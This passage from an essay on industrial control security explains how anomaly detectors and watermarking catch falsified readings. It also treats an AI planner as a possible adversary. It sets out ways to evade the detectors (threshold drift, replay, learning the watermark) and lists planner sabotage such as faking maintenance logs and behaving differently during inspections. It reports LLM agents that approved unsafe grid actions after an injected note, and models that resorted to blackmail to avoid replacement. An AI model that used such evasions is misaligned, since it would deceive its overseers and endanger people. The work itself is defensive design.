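The simplest detector raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold *τ*. Suppose an attacker freezes the level reading at 1.50 metres while the pump delivers 10 litres a second. After one minute the level should have risen 0.12 metres, to 1.62. If the flow meters still correctly report 10 litres a second in and 8 out, the residual is −0.12 metres, and a threshold of 0.05 would have triggered an alarm after 25 seconds.

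The residual detects false readings, but it stays near zero when the planner floods the tank and reports the level truthfully, because the water then behaves as the equation predicts. The owner needs the check on commands to catch that case.

A very low threshold isn't practical, because real instruments are slightly wrong. A meter that reads the inflow 1 per cent too high overstates it by 0.1 litres a second, which makes the predicted level 6 millimetres too high after a minute and 36 centimetres too high after an hour. Detectors therefore usually restart the prediction from each new reading. But then the frozen display produces a residual of only 2 millimetres every second. If ripples on the water regularly cause residuals of 4 millimetres, the owner might set the threshold at 5, and the frozen display would never set off the alarm.

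A cumulative test solves this by adding up small residuals:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + |*r*(*t*)| − *δ*)

Here *δ* is an allowance for normal error, and the alarm sounds when *S* exceeds *τ*. With an allowance of 1 millimetre and a threshold of 20 millimetres, the frozen display adds 1 millimetre to the sum each second and sets off the alarm after about 20 seconds. Brief ripples add little, because subtracting the allowance brings the sum back towards zero.

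Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, found that most earlier research had used the simple test. They compared it with the cumulative test on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one attack, which only the cumulative test caught, they kept an acid pump running after the controller had ordered it to stop, and sent back false messages that it had stopped.

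### Drifting under the threshold

An attacker who knows the allowance can stay within it. If the planner commands 9 litres a second instead of 10, the level rises 1 millimetre a second. If the display is frozen, the residual equals the allowance and, leaving noise aside, the sum never grows. The tank would overflow after 25 minutes without triggering an alarm.

Urbina and colleagues built their main experiments around such an attacker, who knows the model, the test and the threshold and adjusts the attack whenever the defender changes them. This attacker always evades the detector, so the usual measure, the share of attacks caught, would always be zero. The researchers instead measured how much harm an undetected attacker could do in a given time, and how often the detector raised a false alarm at the same setting.

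One of their targets was a tank whose inlet closes when the level reading reaches 0.8 metres and which overflows at 1.1 metres. To spill water, the attacker has to hide 0.3 metres of depth by making the reading rise more slowly than the level. They ran 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each. With the simple test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the test's threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative test prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes. That rate is rough because it comes from about three alarms in eight hours of normal running.

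A more detailed model of the process can slow the attacker. The attacker also tried to push the water's pH below 5, which would damage the plant's filters. Reaching that level took less than three minutes against a detector that used a simple model and more than five against one that used a detailed model. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against every model.

Urbina and colleagues found false readings easier to hide than false commands. An attacker who controls a sensor can choose a number that keeps the residual small, whereas one who controls a pump has to predict how the process will respond. In a simulation of a power grid's frequency, a controller that adds up past errors and corrects them eventually cancelled the effect of any undetected attack on the equipment, although the frequency could swing widely at first. The controller gave no such protection against false readings,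 because it was correcting errors calculated from those readings.

### When every reading is a recording

The attacker now records ten minutes during which the pump delivers 8 litres a second and the users draw 8. He then runs the pump at 10 and replays the recorded level and both recorded flows. The predicted level is 1.5 + (0.008 − 0.008) / 1 = 1.5 metres, the reading is 1.5, and the residual is zero. Because the recording came from the same tank, with real ripples and meter error, it fits the equation as well as live readings would, and no threshold on the residual can tell the two apart.

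The attacker must also hide the command, because a detector that receives the pump's command to deliver 10 would flag a recorded inflow of 8. Stuxnet's code did this during its 21-second replay by blocking the program's normal commands before they reached the valves.

*Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson, reports that a detector can catch replayed readings in some plants but not in others, depending on the control loop and on how the detector estimates the state of the process. In some systems, the estimate and the replayed readings move further apart until an alarm is certain. In others, the initial mismatch dies away, and the detector then raises no more alarms than it would in normal operation. A tank whose controller steadily corrects the level belongs to the second group.

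### A random variation in the pump rate

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed detecting replayed readings with a method researchers now call watermarking. The defender adds a small random variation to each command and checks whether the readings follow it. Replayed readings follow the variations from when the attacker recorded them, so they don't match the current ones.

In the tank example, whose figures are invented, the pump's drive adds a random amount to the planner's requested rate every ten seconds, typically half a litre a second up or down. Over ten seconds this changes the level by about 5 millimetres. Ripples and small changes in demand change it by about 2 millimetres. Both changes in level are standard deviations, so their average squares are 25 and 4.

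The detector knows the watermark, so it includes the watermark in its prediction. If the readings are live and honest, only the ripples remain, and the average squared residual is 4. In a replay, the recorded watermark remains in the reading and the detector subtracts today's watermark, which has nothing to do with it. The average becomes 4 + 25 + 25 = 54. For one sensor, with *σ* for the ordinary noise and *w* for the watermark's effect on the level, the formulas are:

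- normal operation: average of (*r* / *σ*)² = 1
- replay: average of (*r* / *σ*)² = 1 + 2(*w* / *σ*)² = 1 + 2 × 25 / 4 = 13.5

The formula Liu, Mo and Johansson give for many sensors has the same structure. Suppose the detector averages the squared residual over five minutes and raises an alarm above 8, twice the normal value. If the noise follows a bell curve, the detector would raise a false alarm about once every four days. It would almost always catch the replay within seven minutes, before the float switch would act at ten.

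The variation makes control slightly worse. If the controller corrects half of any error every ten seconds, the level normally wanders by about 2 millimetres, and the watermark raises this to 6. Nobody would notice that in a 3-metre tank, but in the earlier robot arm experiment, an error of 2 millimetres was enough to ruin a machined part. The loss of control performance and the increase in the residual both grow in proportion to the watermark's variance, so a designer can set an acceptable loss and get the strongest detection possible within it.

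Later work tries to improve this trade-off. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for owners who have no accurate model of their plant, which learns how the plant responds while it runs. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) proposes feeding back a randomly delayed estimate of the plant's state instead of pure noise. It suggests that this could detect attacks better with less loss of control performance, though the analysis is much harder.

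### Why one test is not enough

Satchidanandan and Kumar consider a stronger attacker who controls the sensor and can invent any reading. The defender may publish the watermark's average size but keeps its values secret, and runs two tests. The first is the test above. The second leaves the watermark out of the prediction, so the average squared prediction error should equal noise plus watermark, which is 29 in the tank. The table shows what five kinds of readings would produce.

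| Readings the detector receives | First test (should be 4) | Second test (should be 29) |
|---|---|---|
| Live and honest | 4 | 29 |
| Replay of an earlier period with its own watermark | 54 | 29 |
| Simulated readings without a watermark | 29 | 4 |
| Live readings with every unexplained change reduced to 72 per cent | 4 | 15 |
| Simulated readings from an attacker who knows the watermark | 4 | 29 |

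The fourth row shows why Satchidanandan and Kumar need both tests. The sensor can measure only the sum of the watermark and the ripples. If it scales that sum down by the right amount, it passes the first test but fails the second. They prove that a sensor that passes both tests indefinitely can add only distortions whose average power is zero.

That guarantee is weaker for the tank than it sounds. It applies to an unlimited run of readings, but a real detector has to decide within minutes or hours. The proof that the false level also stays close to the true one holds only for a process that returns to balance on its own. Nothing pushes the tank's level back, so small errors add up. An attacker could take live readings, which contain the correct watermark, and subtract a further half millimetre every ten seconds while pumping slightly too much. The first test would average 4.25, well within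 normal variation. After 6 hours and 40 minutes he would have hidden 1.2 metres of water, enough to reach the float switch.

A test over a longer period would catch him, because his subtractions add up to 180 millimetres over an hour, while ripples would typically add up to 38. But he could make the readings drift even more slowly, until the drift is too small to distinguish from the flow meters' calibration error. Passing a watermark check is good evidence that readings are current, but weaker evidence that they are accurate.

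### Keeping the watermark from the planner

The defence fails completely in the last row of the table. An attacker who knows the watermark can simulate a quiet tank that responds to it correctly, and so pass both tests. The defence would fail in the same way if the planner both chose the pump rate and generated the watermark. The random watermark has to be added below the planner, in the controller or the motor drive, and the planner must not be able to read or predict it, or to reprogram the device that generates it.

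The planner could also learn the watermark indirectly, by subtracting the rate it asked for from the reading of a precise inflow meter. To prevent this, the owner could give the planner only hourly averages from that meter and send the detailed readings only to the detector. The planner still needs the level, which contains the watermark mixed with ripples. Satchidanandan and Kumar designed their tests for an attacker who sees the watermark mixed with noise in this way.

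Watermark tests also assume that the actuator can be trusted. A watermark generated inside the controllers at Natanz would not have helped, because Stuxnet's code was running there too. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues also found, according to Liu, Mo and Johansson, that the original scheme fails against attackers who can work out how the plant behaves. No such test can catch the covert attack described earlier, in which the attacker controls every sensor and actuator. To catch it, the detector needs at least one reading that arrives by a route the attacker can't change.

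### A gate that shares the planner's evidence

Designers of AI systems for power grids often plan for a language model to propose an action and for a separate program, called a gate, to calculate the action's effects and decide whether to allow it. The gate does the same job as the check on pump rates described above. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested what happens when the gate and the AI agent use the same false information.

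The test concerned solar power on a local distribution network. Solar panels raise the voltage on nearby lines when they export electricity, so the operator caps their output. The agent receives a request to raise the caps, which is unsafe if the voltage anywhere would exceed 105 per cent of its normal value. The agent and the gate both rely on the same estimate of the network's state, built from a few utility sensors, load forecasts, equipment records, and solar panel data that passes through the manufacturers' cloud services. If that data makes the voltage look lower than it is, the agent proposes a larger export and the gate approves it. Because both used the same numbers, the gate's approval is not evidence that the export is safe.

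Xia simulated a standard test network with 26 solar installations and hid its true state from the agents and the gates. The attacker could falsify all the data from the solar panels but not the utility's own sensors or the customers' smart meters. The 1,654 requests were deliberately close to the limit. Without an attack, a gate that calculated the effects and screened for bad data would have rejected 99 per cent of the unsafe requests used in this part of the test. Under attack it approved 95 per cent of them, even though the attacker typically changed no reported voltage by more than about half a per cent.

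| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and bad-data screening | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a safety margin of 0.5 per cent | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a safety margin of 1 per cent | 22% | 100% |
| Asks the solar panels for four voltages again | 94% | 3% |
| Compares four smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
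| Adds the predicted rise to the four meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, followed by a probe | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the solar panels again failed because the attacker gave the same false answers. Comparing the meters with the estimate was little better than chance, because the attacker could confine the error to a few places and keep it within the meters' normal inaccuracy. The meters were most useful when the gate added the voltage rise it expected from the request to the measured voltage, instead of the estimated one, and checked the total against the limit. Xia also fed the same four readings into the estimate, but there they were combined with the false solar data and corrected only about a sixth of the error. With both methods tuned to the same rate of false rejections, the corrected estimate let through 32 per cent of unsafe requests, against 8 per cent for the direct check.

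### Testing the grid with part of the request

In the probe, the gate releases half of the requested export, measures the change in voltage at the four meters and compares it with the change it predicted. A constant error in a meter cancels out, because the gate uses only the difference between two readings. If releasing half could be unsafe when the true response is one and a half times the prediction, the gate releases a quarter instead.

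Suppose, again with invented figures, that a meter reads 103 per cent of normal voltage and the gate predicts that a request will add 1.6 points, for an acceptable total of 104.6. Carrying out half of the request should add 0.8 points, but the meter shows a rise of 1.4. At that rate the full request would add about 2.8 points and reach 105.8, so the gate rejects it. The half-step has raised the voltage only to 104.4.

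The probe barely changes the result in the table, because false solar data affects the estimated voltage much more than the predicted rise. The probe does help when the operator's records are wrong. The worst error was recording a solar panel on the wrong one of the network's three phases, which are separate conductors with their own voltages. With that error, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests, the meter check 28 per cent, and the meter check with the probe 12 per cent. The meters were less independent here than they seemed, because the records that mislabelled the panels also determined which phase each meter belonged to.

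Xia then let the attacker adapt to the new gate. The attacker reported that the panels were already close to full output, so the gate predicted a very small rise and let through 87 per cent of unsafe requests. To prevent this, Xia calculated the rise from the caps that the operator had set instead of the reported output. Adapted attacks still got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through, but only 1.7 per cent of those that would have exceeded the limit by more than half a point.

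In November 2026 Xia put three Claude models in the agent's place. Without a gate, the models usually consulted the smart meters on their own, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation under the two false-data attacks. But when the data contained a note saying verification wasn't required, Haiku 5.5 approved two unsafe requests in full and Sonnet 5.5 approved one. In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, and did so in 93 to 100 per cent of episodes. Making the call compulsory didn't reduce violations, because the gate's mistakes caused almost all the remaining ones.

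The result more relevant to a planner that means harm comes from a simple script that never called the gate. The script's approvals caused a violation in all 52 unsafe cases with false data when using the gate was optional, and in none when it was compulsory, though the script then got no safe requests through either.

These results come from one simulated network, one family of AI models and an attacker with a limited set of methods, so the percentages may not carry over to a real grid. Whatever the percentages, a checker that relies on the same display as the planner will miss a false reading. If the display shows a tank's level as 1.5 metres when the water is at the rim, both will accept 1.5 metres.

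### What the float switch does without detection

A detector needs a correct model, at least one reading the attacker can't change, a sensible threshold, and a person or program that responds to the alarm in time. The float switch needs a float that moves and an intact wire. It acts at 2.7 metres whether the cause is a replay, a slow drift, a watermark the planner has learned, or an honest mistake.

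False alarms make the difference larger. In the test by Urbina and colleagues, preventing a spill meant accepting one false alarm every 170 minutes, or about 3,100 a year. If a plant suffers one real attack in ten years, its staff would have to act on the one real alarm among about 31,000. The operators at the Saudi refinery had stopped responding to far fewer alarms than that. A program wouldn't tire, but if it stopped the pump at every alarm, it would cut off the inflow about eight times a day. Urbina and colleagues call the response to alerts one of the biggest open problems, and say that an automatic response must keep the plant safe even when the alarm is false. The float switch largely avoids this problem, because stopping the pump at 2.7 metres is right whatever raised the level.

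A float switch can't replace a detector everywhere, because many kinds of harm have no equivalent switch. For example, no simple switch cuts the power when water becomes too acidic, though an owner could fit an acid tank too small to push the pH below 5 even if the pump emptied it. For damage that builds up slowly, such as wear on a motor, a residual may be the only warning.

The cumulative test and the float switch also work well together. If the flow readings are genuine, the test detects a frozen display in about 20 seconds, which leaves staff more than nine minutes to find the cause before the switch acts. If the test fails, the switch can provide the missing reading. A second contact on the float, wired to a bell in the control room, would ring at 2.7 metres while the display still showed 1.5, giving staff a residual of 1.2 metres that nobody could remove by changing data.

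## How the cases compare, and how far they apply to an AI planner

A float switch is easy to recommend for an invented tank, but attackers on real plants faced whatever protections had been installed years earlier, usually to guard against ordinary faults. Here are the answers for each case to the four questions asked about the tank at the start.

| Case | Position | Commands | What operators saw | What exposed it | What limited the harm |
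|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Former site supervisor with the supplier's equipment | Stop or run pumps, change settings, disable alarms | Faults that looked like a bad installation | A log of radio traffic and a renumbered station | Technicians running pumps by hand, until one station overflowed |
| Natanz, overpressure attack | Code inside the controllers | Close shut-off valves | A 21-second recording of normal readings | Nothing at the time | The code's own stopping conditions |
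| Natanz, rotor-speed attack | Code inside the controllers | Change the motors' frequency | Normal, constant speeds | A Belarusian antivirus company | The Cascade Protection System |
| Volkswagen, to 2015 | Maker of the car | Use dirtier engine settings outside tests | Clean laboratory results | Instruments on the road | Nothing, until regulators acted |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Dispatchers' accounts and workstations | Open breakers | Breakers opening while they were locked out | The blackout itself | Crews closing breakers by hand |
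| Ukraine, 2016 | Malware on the control network | Open breakers | Not published | The blackout itself | Unclear, though the attack on the relays failed |
| Saudi refinery, 2017 | Stolen credentials and an engineering workstation | Load new code into safety controllers | Normal screens, then a shutdown | A check inside the safety controllers | The same check |
| Kansas water plant, 2019 | Former employee's working login | Shut down the plant, turn off a filter | Not published | Not published, though investigators traced a phone | Not published |
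| Newag trains (alleged, and denied by Newag) | Maker of the train | Stop trains that other firms had serviced | Sound trains that would not move | Researchers who read the program | Unclear |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Access to the SCADA server | Probably open breakers | Not published | The blackout itself | Not published |
| Polish heat plant, 2025 | Factory password, reached over a shared network | Stop the controllers and lock them | A stopped turbine, blamed on a contractor | A national agency that knew of other attacks | Staff resetting controllers and reloading backups |

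Several table cells are empty because little information is public. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Kansas Water Utility* (2025) found no documented details of the impact at the utility, and concluded only that some systems may have been unavailable until someone restarted them.

### Patterns, and the cases that break them

In every case the equipment obeyed because the command arrived in a form it accepted. The intruders tried to exploit a flaw in the plant equipment itself in only two attacks, and both times they targeted a protection device. Triton used a flaw to take over the safety controllers, and the 2016 attackers tried to use one against a protective relay. Neither attack seems to have achieved its purpose. Perhaps protections are harder to subvert than ordinary controllers, but two cases are very few, and Natanz is evidence against the idea. The protection system there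 ran on ordinary Siemens controllers, and Stuxnet took it over without exploiting a flaw in them.

Staff mistook sabotage for a malfunction at Maroochy, at the refinery in June 2017 and at the Polish heat plant, and the engineers at Natanz probably did too. Langner writes that control engineers call the search for such a fault chasing a demon in the machine. Staff lost about two months to the mistake at Maroochy, another two at the refinery and almost nothing in Poland. Ukraine in 2015 is the clear exception, because dispatchers locked out of their workstations while the breakers open are unlikely to suspect a malfunction. Being mistaken for an ordinary fault mostly helps an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed.

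Evidence the attacker couldn't reach exposed some of the cases. The road instruments are a clear example. Yager's radio log is a weaker one, because the intruder once shut Yager's computer out of the network. The refinery is not an example, because the check that failed there ran inside the controllers the intruders were altering. MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack* notes that if Triton failed, the attackers' tool was supposed to return the controller to normal running, and if that took too long, to overwrite the malicious program with invalid data. A slightly better version might have left investigators very little evidence.

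Physical or manual means clearly limited the harm only in Ukraine in 2015 and at the Polish plant. At Maroochy, similar manual work failed to contain the harm because people could not be at 142 stations at once. SANS, writing about the Ukrainian blackout, warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. At the refinery and in the rotor-speed attack, the protection that worked was itself a computer. E&E News compares a Triconex controller to a household circuit breaker, which trips automatically. The comparison is fair, except that a household breaker has no program for an intruder to replace. The Cascade Protection System kept working only because the attackers did not tamper with it.

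### Where a planner resembles an insider

Like Boden before he resigned, a planner knows the process, has the owner's authorisation to act, and writes text that staff read.

An AI planner may know the plant better than any attacker in the table did. Stuxnet's makers had to fix their assumptions about the cascades in advance, and Langner points out that a small oversight could have crashed the program and alerted the engineers. A planner gets current readings, and somebody normally tells it when the plant replaces a pump, because it needs to know that to do its job. But it lacks information that no instrument records. A technician walking past the tank can see a wet floor or hear a bad bearing, and the planner learns of it only if the technician types it in.

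Koelemij (2026), who has worked in process automation for more than 45 years, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the danger depends less on a model's abilities than on what it is allowed to change. A model that understands a reactor but only advises may mislead an operator, whereas one that can change setpoints can alter the reactor's operation directly.

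The owner can limit an AI planner's access more easily than an employee's. An employee can do more than he is authorised to do. For example, a technician who isn't supposed to open a cabinet can usually still open it. A planner can act directly only through its connections, and the owner can list those and remove any the planner doesn't need. The planner can't turn a key switch itself, though it can ask somebody to.

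An AI planner's influence over people is harder to limit. Koelemij notes that advice alone can affect how staff interpret alarms, which repairs they do first and how they understand the limits of the process. Boden sent false messages and benefited when the engineers blamed the installation. A planner could write a plausible version of that explanation in every shift log.

### Where the comparison fails

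An employer can end a person's access on the day he leaves, though the Kansas water district failed to do so. An AI planner needs its access for as long as it is in use, so an owner who suspects it must either leave it connected or run the plant some other way. If the plant can run for a week on conventional controls, the owner can disconnect the planner on a suspicion. Otherwise the owner will probably wait for proof, which took nearly two months at Maroochy.

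Outsiders can be hard to remove too. E&E News reported that after the refinery's August shutdown, staff changed passwords and added login codes sent by text message, but the intruders captured the codes by changing phone numbers in the company's contact lists. Still, the refinery could at least try to lock them out without losing its operators.

A planner also acts faster than a person. Several people worked at once to open the Ukrainian breakers in 2015, and a planner could send the same commands in seconds. This speed matters a great deal for breakers, which respond immediately, but less for the tank, where a pump delivering 10 litres a second still needs ten minutes to bring the water to the float switch.

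The number of copies may be the bigger difference. A supplier can install one model in hundreds of plants, and if one copy responds badly to an unusual situation, the others probably will too. Joe Weiss makes a similar point about control equipment in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industrial control systems* (2017). A few vendors supply most of it, often with the same default passwords, so a weakness at one site can affect every site that uses the product. Boden's grudge, by contrast, was not evidence about other site supervisors. Copies also help investigators, because a harmful command at one plant is a reason to check every plant that runs the same version.

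A planner may have no intent to cause harm. The ExploitGym agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked. An investigator looking for a motive, such as a refused job application, could find none. Without a motive, there is also one less limit on the harm. Neither Boden nor Travnichek seems to have wanted to kill anyone, which probably limited what they did, but nobody can say where a planner pursuing a badly chosen target would stop.

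Punishment doesn't deter a planner either. Boden was sentenced to two years, and Abrams and Weiss report that the judge also ordered him to reimburse the council for the clean-up. The prospect of such penalties must deter some people, though it didn't deter him. A planner has no liberty or savings to lose. The nearest equivalent is a threat to replace it, but that might make matters worse, because models in Anthropic's tests resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Penalties can still influence the people around the planner, such as a supplier who would have to pay for a flood.

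Human insiders leave physical traces. Idaho National Laboratory lists Boden's vehicle near the pumping stations among the signs that staff might have noticed. A planner leaves only data, but its owner can keep far more data on it than any employer has on a technician. Stringfellow, the engineer in charge at Maroochy, concluded that control systems must record every access and command. Zhou and colleagues kept such a record of an AI model in PLCBench. The program around the model logged every action with its arguments and result, and kept the full transcript even when it shortened the history the model could see.

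An owner can also keep the planner's written reasoning, though it may not give the real reason for a command. The owner can also do something that is impossible with a technician, which is to rerun the decision, perhaps fifty times, with the same version and the same readings, and see how often the planner repeats the harmful command.

### Whether to assume an adversary

Some engineers think that who or what sends a harmful command should hardly affect the design. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argued that security analysis should focus less on threats and more on the structure that lets a loss happen. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends a hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had developed for accidents. A team starts with the losses it can't accept and works back to the system states that could lead to them.

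For the tank, the loss might be water on the floor. The team would ask when a pump command could cause it, for example if the pump starts when the tank is full, or if the order to stop comes late or never. At this stage the team doesn't need to know whether the sender is a saboteur, a tired operator or a planner.

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* adds that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. Suppose the planner refills the tank at two in the morning, when electricity is cheap, while a contractor is working inside it under a permit that says the tank will stay empty until six. The pump, the planner and the permit system have all done what their designers intended, but the contractor may drown. The float switch would act far too late to save him. A padlock on the pump's power supply, with the key in his pocket, would protect him from both an accidental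 refill and a deliberate attempt to kill him.

Koelemij reaches a similar design from process safety, which assumes that operators, sensors, software and controllers can all be wrong. He contrasts AI safety's aim of making the system trustworthy with process safety's aim of keeping the plant safe when the system isn't. He considers training and filtering useful, but says they leave a model's underlying capability in place, whereas process engineers prefer to remove a hazard where they can. He would let AI optimise, advise and coordinate, but not change shutdown logic or trip settings, or suppress or bypass a safety function. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the same systems approach to losing control of AI in general, a subject its author finds hard to analyse precisely.

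The first argument against this approach is that people rarely sabotage plants. Weiss writes in The Christian Science Monitor that by July 2016 he had collected more than 800 incidents in control systems. Most were not malicious, and nobody had identified most of them as cyber incidents. He thinks insiders who unknowingly create a weakness matter much more than the few who mean harm. His examples include a shutdown at the Hatch nuclear plant and the rupture of a gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, in 2010. An owner could reasonably conclude that the money should go on a planner that makes fewer mistakes and on training the people who connect equipment to it. Weiss himself argues for protective hardware instead.

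The usual reply, that a barrier against any command also stops mistaken ones, is largely right, but an adversarial planner can deliberately stay just short of the barrier's limit. It might hold the tank at 2.6 metres because the switch trips at 2.7. A mistaken planner might also hold it there, but by chance. A design tested only against random mistakes can therefore look safer than it is.

The cases are also a biased sample, because all of them were discovered. Hassanzadeh and colleagues wrote their review partly because the water sector had no comprehensive public record of incidents. Suppose a hundred plants were sabotaged and only ten found out, eight of them through an instrument the attacker couldn't reach. Anyone who studied only those ten would conclude that such instruments usually expose sabotage, although they exposed it at only 8 per cent of the plants. Famous cases skew the comparison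 too. Stuxnet had a state's resources behind it, so its techniques may be a poor guide to how an AI planner with a badly chosen target would behave.

Weiss thinks the bias runs towards complacency. In Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks*, he lists attacks that caused physical damage and complains that the security industry ignores them. He supposes it does so because network monitoring didn't find them. His claim is plausible, but others would need to check his list. Supporters of the any-command design can also reply that they need the cases only to show that such harm is possible, not how common it is.

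That reply fails when the protection has drawbacks. Strict limits reduce output and can cause harm. If the owner prevents floods by fitting a pump that can't deliver more than 9 litres a second, the level falls 2 millimetres a second on a hot day when the users draw 11, and the tank is dry in twelve and a half minutes.

Added safety devices can even cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 MIT paper, describes the 1966 near-meltdown of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, in which a piece of zirconium installed as an extra protection played the central part. The paper still argues against the pessimistic view that dangerous, complex systems should not be built because every safeguard makes them more complex. It objects that this view considers only redundancy. For the tank, a simple alternative to redundancy is an overflow pipe that can carry 12 litres a second to a drain.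 The pump delivers 10 litres a second, so the floor stays dry, and the pipe doesn't affect the supply.

Some safeguards are worth their cost even if the planner is never hostile. Suppose that a float switch trips needlessly twice a year, at $5,000 each time, and that a flood costs $2 million. The switch is worth having if it prevents more than one flood in 200 years. If ordinary mistakes would cause one every 50 years, the owner should fit it regardless of the risk from a hostile planner. A watermark does little against an honest mistake in the pump rate, so the risk of false readings has to justify its whole cost. Nobody has a good estimate of how often a planner would produce false readings on purpose.

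The dispute is therefore mostly about the measures that work only against deception. These may be justified at a plant where a failure could kill people, even if the probability of deception is small and poorly known.

### The planner's attacks on the tank

A planner could try a version of each attack on the tank. The water again starts at 1.5 metres, and the users draw 8 litres a second.

Boden stopped pumps and silenced alarms. If the planner stops the pump, the tank will be empty in just over three minutes. The float switch can't help, because it can only cut the power, and a bell wouldn't bring a technician in time. A second float near the bottom, wired to start a standby pump, would keep the water flowing. It would also work if the planner stopped the pump after another firm had serviced it, as the researchers accuse Newag of doing with its trains.

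The replay described earlier is the tank's version of Stuxnet's overpressure attack, and the float switch ends it after ten minutes. A glass tube on the side of the tank, with water at the same height as inside, would show the real level to anyone who looked. The planner can't attempt the replay at all if the display reads directly from the sensor.

The rotor-speed attack damaged machines while the process looked steady. A planner could wear out the pump's motor in a similar way. If it repeatedly runs the pump at 10 litres a second for 40 seconds and then stops it for 10 seconds, the average inflow is 8 litres a second. The level never moves by more than 8 centimetres and the float switch never acts, but the motor starts 72 times an hour. A relay that keeps the pump running for at least five minutes after every start, unless the float cuts the power, would reduce the starts to about ten an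 hour.

Weiss describes a larger version of this problem. In the 2007 Aurora test, Idaho National Laboratory remotely opened and reclosed relays out of step with the grid, which destroyed a large diesel generator. According to Weiss, software defences would not have detected this and only dedicated hardware prevents it, but very few utilities had installed any by 2016.

Triton attacked the protection itself. The planner can't load a program into a float switch, but it can write in the maintenance log that the switch is faulty and ask a technician to bypass it until a spare arrives. It could also keep postponing the switch's test. Koelemij counts delayed maintenance among the small, individually plausible changes that a compromised AI system could use to reduce a plant's safety margin. The defence is a rule that nobody bypasses the switch without first lifting the float by hand to check that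 it works, and a test calendar that the planner can't edit.

The attackers in Ukraine relied on hitting many sites at once. A planner that runs thirty such tanks could do the same by stopping every pump at the same moment. Standby pumps would cover the tanks that have them. A crew would have to visit the others, and their work would be much shorter if each controller had a switch that disconnects the planner and returns the controller to a fixed setpoint of 1.5 metres. The switch has to work without the network, because the planner might also destroy the remote connections, as the Ukrainian attackers did. A planner that copied the Polish attack would lock the controllers with a password. The owner can prevent this by giving the planner an account that can only write setpoints.

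Volkswagen's software cut its cars' emissions when it detected a test. A planner that can read the inspector's calendar could similarly hold the tank at 1.5 metres during visits and at 2.6 metres the rest of the time. Nothing spills at 2.6 metres, but if the float stuck and the users stopped drawing water while the pump delivered 8 litres a second, the tank would overflow in 50 seconds instead of about three minutes. A battery-powered recorder fixed to the tank would show the level between visits, if someone other than the planner read it.

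The float switch does nothing about the quality of the water. Suppose the planner also sets the dose of disinfectant, which is normally 1 milligram per litre and must not fall below 0.5 (both figures are invented). The planner cuts the dose by 1 per cent a day. The water level stays normal and the pump runs smoothly, but after 69 days the water is no longer safe. An alarm that compares each reading with the previous day's would never sound, because the daily change of about 0.01 milligrams per litre is smaller than the instrument's error. An alarm set at 0.8 milligrams per litre would sound on day 23, leaving more than six weeks to act. It would need its own instrument, with readings sent by a route the planner can't alter.

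A sudden change in dose is easier to catch. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Oldsmar* (2025) examines what it treats as an attack on a water plant in Florida. The plant had alarms for dangerous chemical levels, and officials said the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the water supply. That delay was a physical protection that needed no command to work, but it helps only if an alarm sounds at the start. Against the slow reduction in the tank, it would add a day or so to the 69 days.

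The dose needs its own barrier. A small second dosing pump with a fixed speed, wired to run whenever the main pump runs, could supply 0.5 milligrams per litre whatever the planner chose. To prevent an overdose, the owner could fit a main dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful amount. Someone would still have to refill the disinfectant and test the water by hand now and then, and report the result to a person rather than to the planner.
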